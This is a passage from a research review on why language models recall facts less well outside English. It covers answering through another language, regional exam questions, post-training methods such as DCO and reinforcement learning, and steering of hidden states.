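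Calderon and colleagues didn't test other languages, so their results apply to Greek only by analogy. Reversing a question made recall harder, but rewording it made no detectable difference, and a change of language could resemble either. Their results for obscure facts are more useful. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% from the most-visited, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-visited. A model that rarely recalls uncommon facts in Greek may therefore have stored more of them than it recalls. This applies less to small models, since the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 hadn't encoded 23% of the facts and the one-billion version hadn't encoded 85%.

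### Answering through another language

Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test across languages in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*. They used facts about 2,000 subjects from the data set that Ifergan and colleagues built for their editing experiments. In a Japanese prompt, for example, they told the model to translate the question into English, answer it, and translate the answer back. They did not change the model's parameters or give it outside information.

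| Language of the question | Direct answer | Reasoning in the same language | Through English | Through a language the model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.5% | 72.6% | 66.5% | 74.3% |
| French | 64.4% | 70.7% | 70.5% | 74.1% |
| Hebrew | 49.4% | 62.2% | 67.9% | 70.3% |
| Arabic | 43.3% | 52.1% | 58.8% | 64.7% |
| Japanese | 39.3% | 52.6% | 67.2% | 70.6% |
| Average of 13 languages | 54.8% | 61.3% | 66.8% | 70.4% |

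With direct answers, the twelve other languages average 12.7 points below English. Reasoning in the language of the question helps English about as much as the others, so a gap of 12.2 points remains. Going through English brings the other languages level with direct answers in English. Not every fact was available in every language, so the averages cover somewhat different questions, but this can't explain the large gains in Japanese and Hebrew.

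Letting the model choose a language cut the share of wrong answers by about a third on average, from 45.2% to 29.6%, and by about half in Japanese. The model had therefore stored many of these facts but needed another language to recall them. Diskind and colleagues chose facts that Wikipedia covers in the language of the question, so the model's training data probably included many of them in Japanese, but the model still couldn't recall them reliably in that language.

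When the model tried 13 languages, at least one attempt was right for 86.9% of questions, though this overstates what the model knows because some answers were lucky guesses. Thirteen attempts in the question's language alone raised the share from 54.8% to 76.3%, about two thirds of the full rise to 86.9%. A majority vote across 13 attempts, with the model choosing the language each time, was right for 74.4% of questions.

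On ECLeKTic, where each fact comes from a single language edition of Wikipedia, going through English raised accuracy by 9 points. Asking the model to work out where the fact came from and then choose a language raised it by 15 points. The choice of language shouldn't matter this much if the model kept every fact in one store that was equally accessible from all languages. The result fits better with the idea that the model recalls a fact most easily in the language in which it learned it, though matching names may also be easier in that language.

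*Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) attributes much of the gap to answers that vary more between attempts in the second language, and reports that averaging repeated answers shrinks it. Diskind and colleagues' results suggest that this variation matters less. When they took a majority vote over 13 attempts in the language of the question, the answer was right 61.2% of the time, no better than the 62.1% for a single attempt.

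### Questions that models miss in both languages

The facts in these tests come from Wikipedia, which developers usually include in training data. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) instead collected over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from local school, professional and licensing exams, and had GPT-5.5 translate them into English. For 13.6% of the questions about regional facts, the tested models as a group did no better than chance in either the original language or English.

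Most of the models probably lack the knowledge needed to answer these questions. Some of the questions may have wrong answer keys or poor translations, which would also produce scores at chance. But the proportion of questions with scores at chance was highest for a few countries, including Ghana and Nigeria, which both had many questions. We would expect this pattern if the training data contained little about those countries.

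Romanou and colleagues also examined regional questions that a model got right in English. Depending on the model, it got between 9.3% and 57.5% of these wrong in the original language. The rate was nearly as high, within 5.8 points, for questions with no regional content, such as mathematics. Most of these errors therefore seem to come from trouble with the language in general, not from particular facts being hard to reach.

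The four strongest models, by contrast, were 4.3 to 9.7 points more accurate on regional questions in the original language than in English. Translation errors may explain part of this gap, but it suggests that asking in English isn't always the best way to get a fact from a model.

### Training a model to agree with itself

A prompt that sends each question through English makes every answer longer. Post-training, a shorter stage after pretraining, could instead make the model answer well directly. In Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, the researchers propose a method called direct consistency optimization (DCO), which uses translated questions and candidate answers but never tells the model which answer is right. (Tianyu Liu, who led this work, is not the Liu of the name-matching and OLMo studies.)

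For a question *x* and answer *y*, with translations *x′* and *y′*, the training aims for

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x) \cdot \rho(y' \mid x')^{\beta}$$

where ρ is the probability the original model gives an answer and β sets how much the other language counts. Suppose a model gives Ottawa 90% and Toronto 10% in English, but Ottawa 40% and Toronto 60% in Swahili. With β equal to 1, the products are 0.36 and 0.06, so Ottawa ends up with 86% in both languages. But if the model had given Toronto 95% in Swahili, Toronto would win in both with 68%. A confident mistake in one language can replace a right answer in the other.

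This happened when the researchers trained the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on English and Swahili. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed on MMMLU, a translated test of academic subjects. It also shows RankC after training, which was 49.4% before.

| Language that counts more | English accuracy | Swahili accuracy | RankC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4.8 | +2.3 | 59.2% |
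| Swahili | −11.7 | +0.2 | 59.5% |
| English | About the same | +4.2 | 56.6% |

The version of the model that lost the most accuracy was also the most consistent across languages. Another method, CALM, trains a model to give the majority answer across languages, whichever language the question is in. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised consistency by 3.0 points but lowered accuracy outside English by 5.0 points.

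In most other cases, DCO raised both. On Qi and colleagues' factual questions, accuracy outside English rose by 12 to 18 points. DCO never supplies the right answers, so this information must have come from the model itself. But DCO can copy an answer from English into Swahili during training, which amounts to teaching the fact again. The better test therefore uses facts that weren't in the training questions.

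Liu and colleagues ran such a test by training Qwen2.5 on 390 questions about high school microeconomics and testing it on other subjects. In languages other than English, accuracy rose by 12.4 points in college mathematics, 7.0 in medical genetics and 3.8 in anatomy. Microeconomics questions can't have taught the model anatomy, so the training must have helped it use knowledge it already had. However, accuracy rose more than three times as much in college mathematics as in anatomy, even though mathematics depends less on recall. Part of the improvement probably came from handling multiple-choice questions better in those languages.

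### PolyFact

*PolyFact* compares several kinds of post-training on the same facts. The data set has 58,807 facts from Wikidata, an online database, each with a multiple-choice question in 12 languages. The researchers trained OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5, both with seven billion parameters, using four methods:

- **Supervised training** shows the model the right answer in each language.
- **DCO** brings the model's preferences in different languages together.
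- **CM-Align** uses the model's English answers as a guide for the other languages.
- **Reinforcement learning** lets the model try answers and makes those that score well more probable.

In the reinforcement learning, the model answers each question in all 12 languages, eight times over. A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong option 0, and anything that isn't one of the options −0.5. If all 12 answers are right, the model gets an extra point, for a total of 13, compared with 11 for 11 right answers and one wrong option. Giving the same wrong option in every language scores 0, so the reward favours agreement only on the right answer. The training compares all of a fact's answers with each other, and facts that the model always gets right or always gets wrong have no effect.

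The table shows changes in percentage points. The last two columns use KLAR, where the model has to write the answer itself.

| Model and method | PolyFact accuracy, nine major languages | PolyFact RankC | KLAR, seven trained languages | KLAR, ten other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 before training | 46.7% | 57.3% | 24.6% | 13.3% |
| Supervised | +4.1 | −0.6 | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| DCO | +0.9 | +5.9 | +6.3 | +4.0 |
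| CM-Align | +3.1 | +1.6 | +11.8 | +8.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | +2.7 | −0.1 | +8.4 | +5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 before training | 54.2% | 62.4% | 47.7% | 35.8% |
| Supervised | +6.9 | +3.3 | +2.8 | +4.1 |
| DCO | +5.2 | +5.9 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| CM-Align | +2.9 | +1.1 | +5.6 | +3.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | +5.2 | +1.6 | +9.4 | +8.2 |

DCO made both models more consistent when the answer options were given, but it didn't help Qwen2.5 write answers without them. Reinforcement learning helped both models write answers, even in languages that weren't part of that training, but it hardly changed OLMo 2's consistency. The share of PolyFact questions that OLMo 2 answered correctly in all 12 languages rose only from 1.7% to 1.9%.

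These gains would be weak evidence of better access if the training had taught the tested facts. The researchers kept all 12 versions of each PolyFact fact in the same part of the data, so no tested fact appears in training in another language. The same person or place can still appear in both the training and test data with different facts, which might help the model guess. Of KLAR's 2,619 facts, 157 (6%) were also in the training data, but the researchers removed overlapping items before scoring, so direct teaching can't explain the improvement on KLAR.

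But most of the improvement came from fixing incoherent answers, not from better recall. Before training, these were OLMo 2's most common failure, and included random numbers, the word "what" and mixtures of languages. In other cases the model seemed to have the fact and to fail only in its last layers, as LLaMA2 had. Asked in Spanish, it ranked "London" highly before training but wrote "Londres" only afterwards.

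The training didn't close the gap between English and the other languages. The researchers say it narrowed the spread between languages, which is true when gains are measured relative to each language's starting accuracy. OLMo 2's accuracy rose by 162% in Arabic, from 7.9% to 20.7%, and by 17% in English. But English started at 62.9%, so it gained almost 11 points, while the other six trained languages gained about 8 points on average.

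On Global MMLU, CM-Align also raised Qwen2.5's agreement across languages (RankC) by 1.6 but lowered its accuracy by 2.0 points in major languages and 3.2 in the others. The share of questions with the same wrong answer in every language rose from 1.2% to 4.0%.

### Steering the hidden states

Researchers can also change a model's hidden states while it answers, without training its parameters. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, did this with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to make its answers to English questions resemble those it gives in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Many of the questions, such as those about the nationality of someone with two citizenships, had more than one acceptable answer.

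Manev estimated a direction in the model's hidden states that separated the answers it preferred in English from those it preferred in the other language, then added a multiple of that direction to the hidden states during each answer. In the main comparison for Bulgarian, this reduced the distance between the two sets of answers from 0.583 to 0.504, on a scale where 0 means identical. A prompt to answer from the perspective of a Bulgarian speaker reduced it slightly more, to 0.490.

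Steering also disturbed answers that needed no correction. In one setting for Bulgarian, it moved the answers for 182 ordinary subjects further from the Bulgarian answers and brought only 36 closer. The prompt changed such answers very little.

Manev concludes that inconsistency depends partly on which stored answer the model selects. That seems right for questions with several acceptable answers, where the model has more than one available and the language of the prompt affects which it gives. The conclusion is less informative about a model that gets the capital of Canada wrong, because Manev measured how similar the answers were, not whether they were correct.

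### How much of the gap better access can close

For well-documented facts, the gap between English and other languages in large models comes mostly from difficulty retrieving stored facts rather than from missing facts. In Diskind and colleagues' test, going through English removed the average difference between English and the other languages, although Arabic was still about 8 points behind. Repeating these facts in each language's training data might also have improved direct answers, but the model could do about as well as in English without that repetition.

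Failure to retrieve a stored fact explains fewer of the errors on facts that few sources state. Letting the model choose a language helped on ECLeKTic, but many answers were still wrong, and the models got some regional exam questions wrong in both languages. No prompt or post-training method can recover a fact the model never stored. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* concludes that models sometimes store a fact but fail to retrieve it, but the fixes it tested for how models match names closed only part of the gap.

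For small models, we can't yet tell how much of the gap between languages comes from missing facts and how much from facts the model has stored but can't reach. OLMo 2 remained far worse in Arabic than in English after every kind of post-training, but these fixes may have failed to reach facts that were there. Oji and colleagues found very limited transfer when their Persian text never mentioned a subject. Their model had learned some of those facts in English, so a better method could in principle have made them available in Persian. Nobody has tried these fixes on that model.

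Howe and Wingate's models needed extra training steps to learn copies of English separately. Even a perfect repair in post-training would come after the developer had paid for such steps, and it couldn't recover facts that the model failed to learn because duplicates had taken up its capacity. A developer with little Persian text has another reason to want sharing during pretraining, since every Persian document that restates a fact from English takes the place of one that could have taught the model something new.
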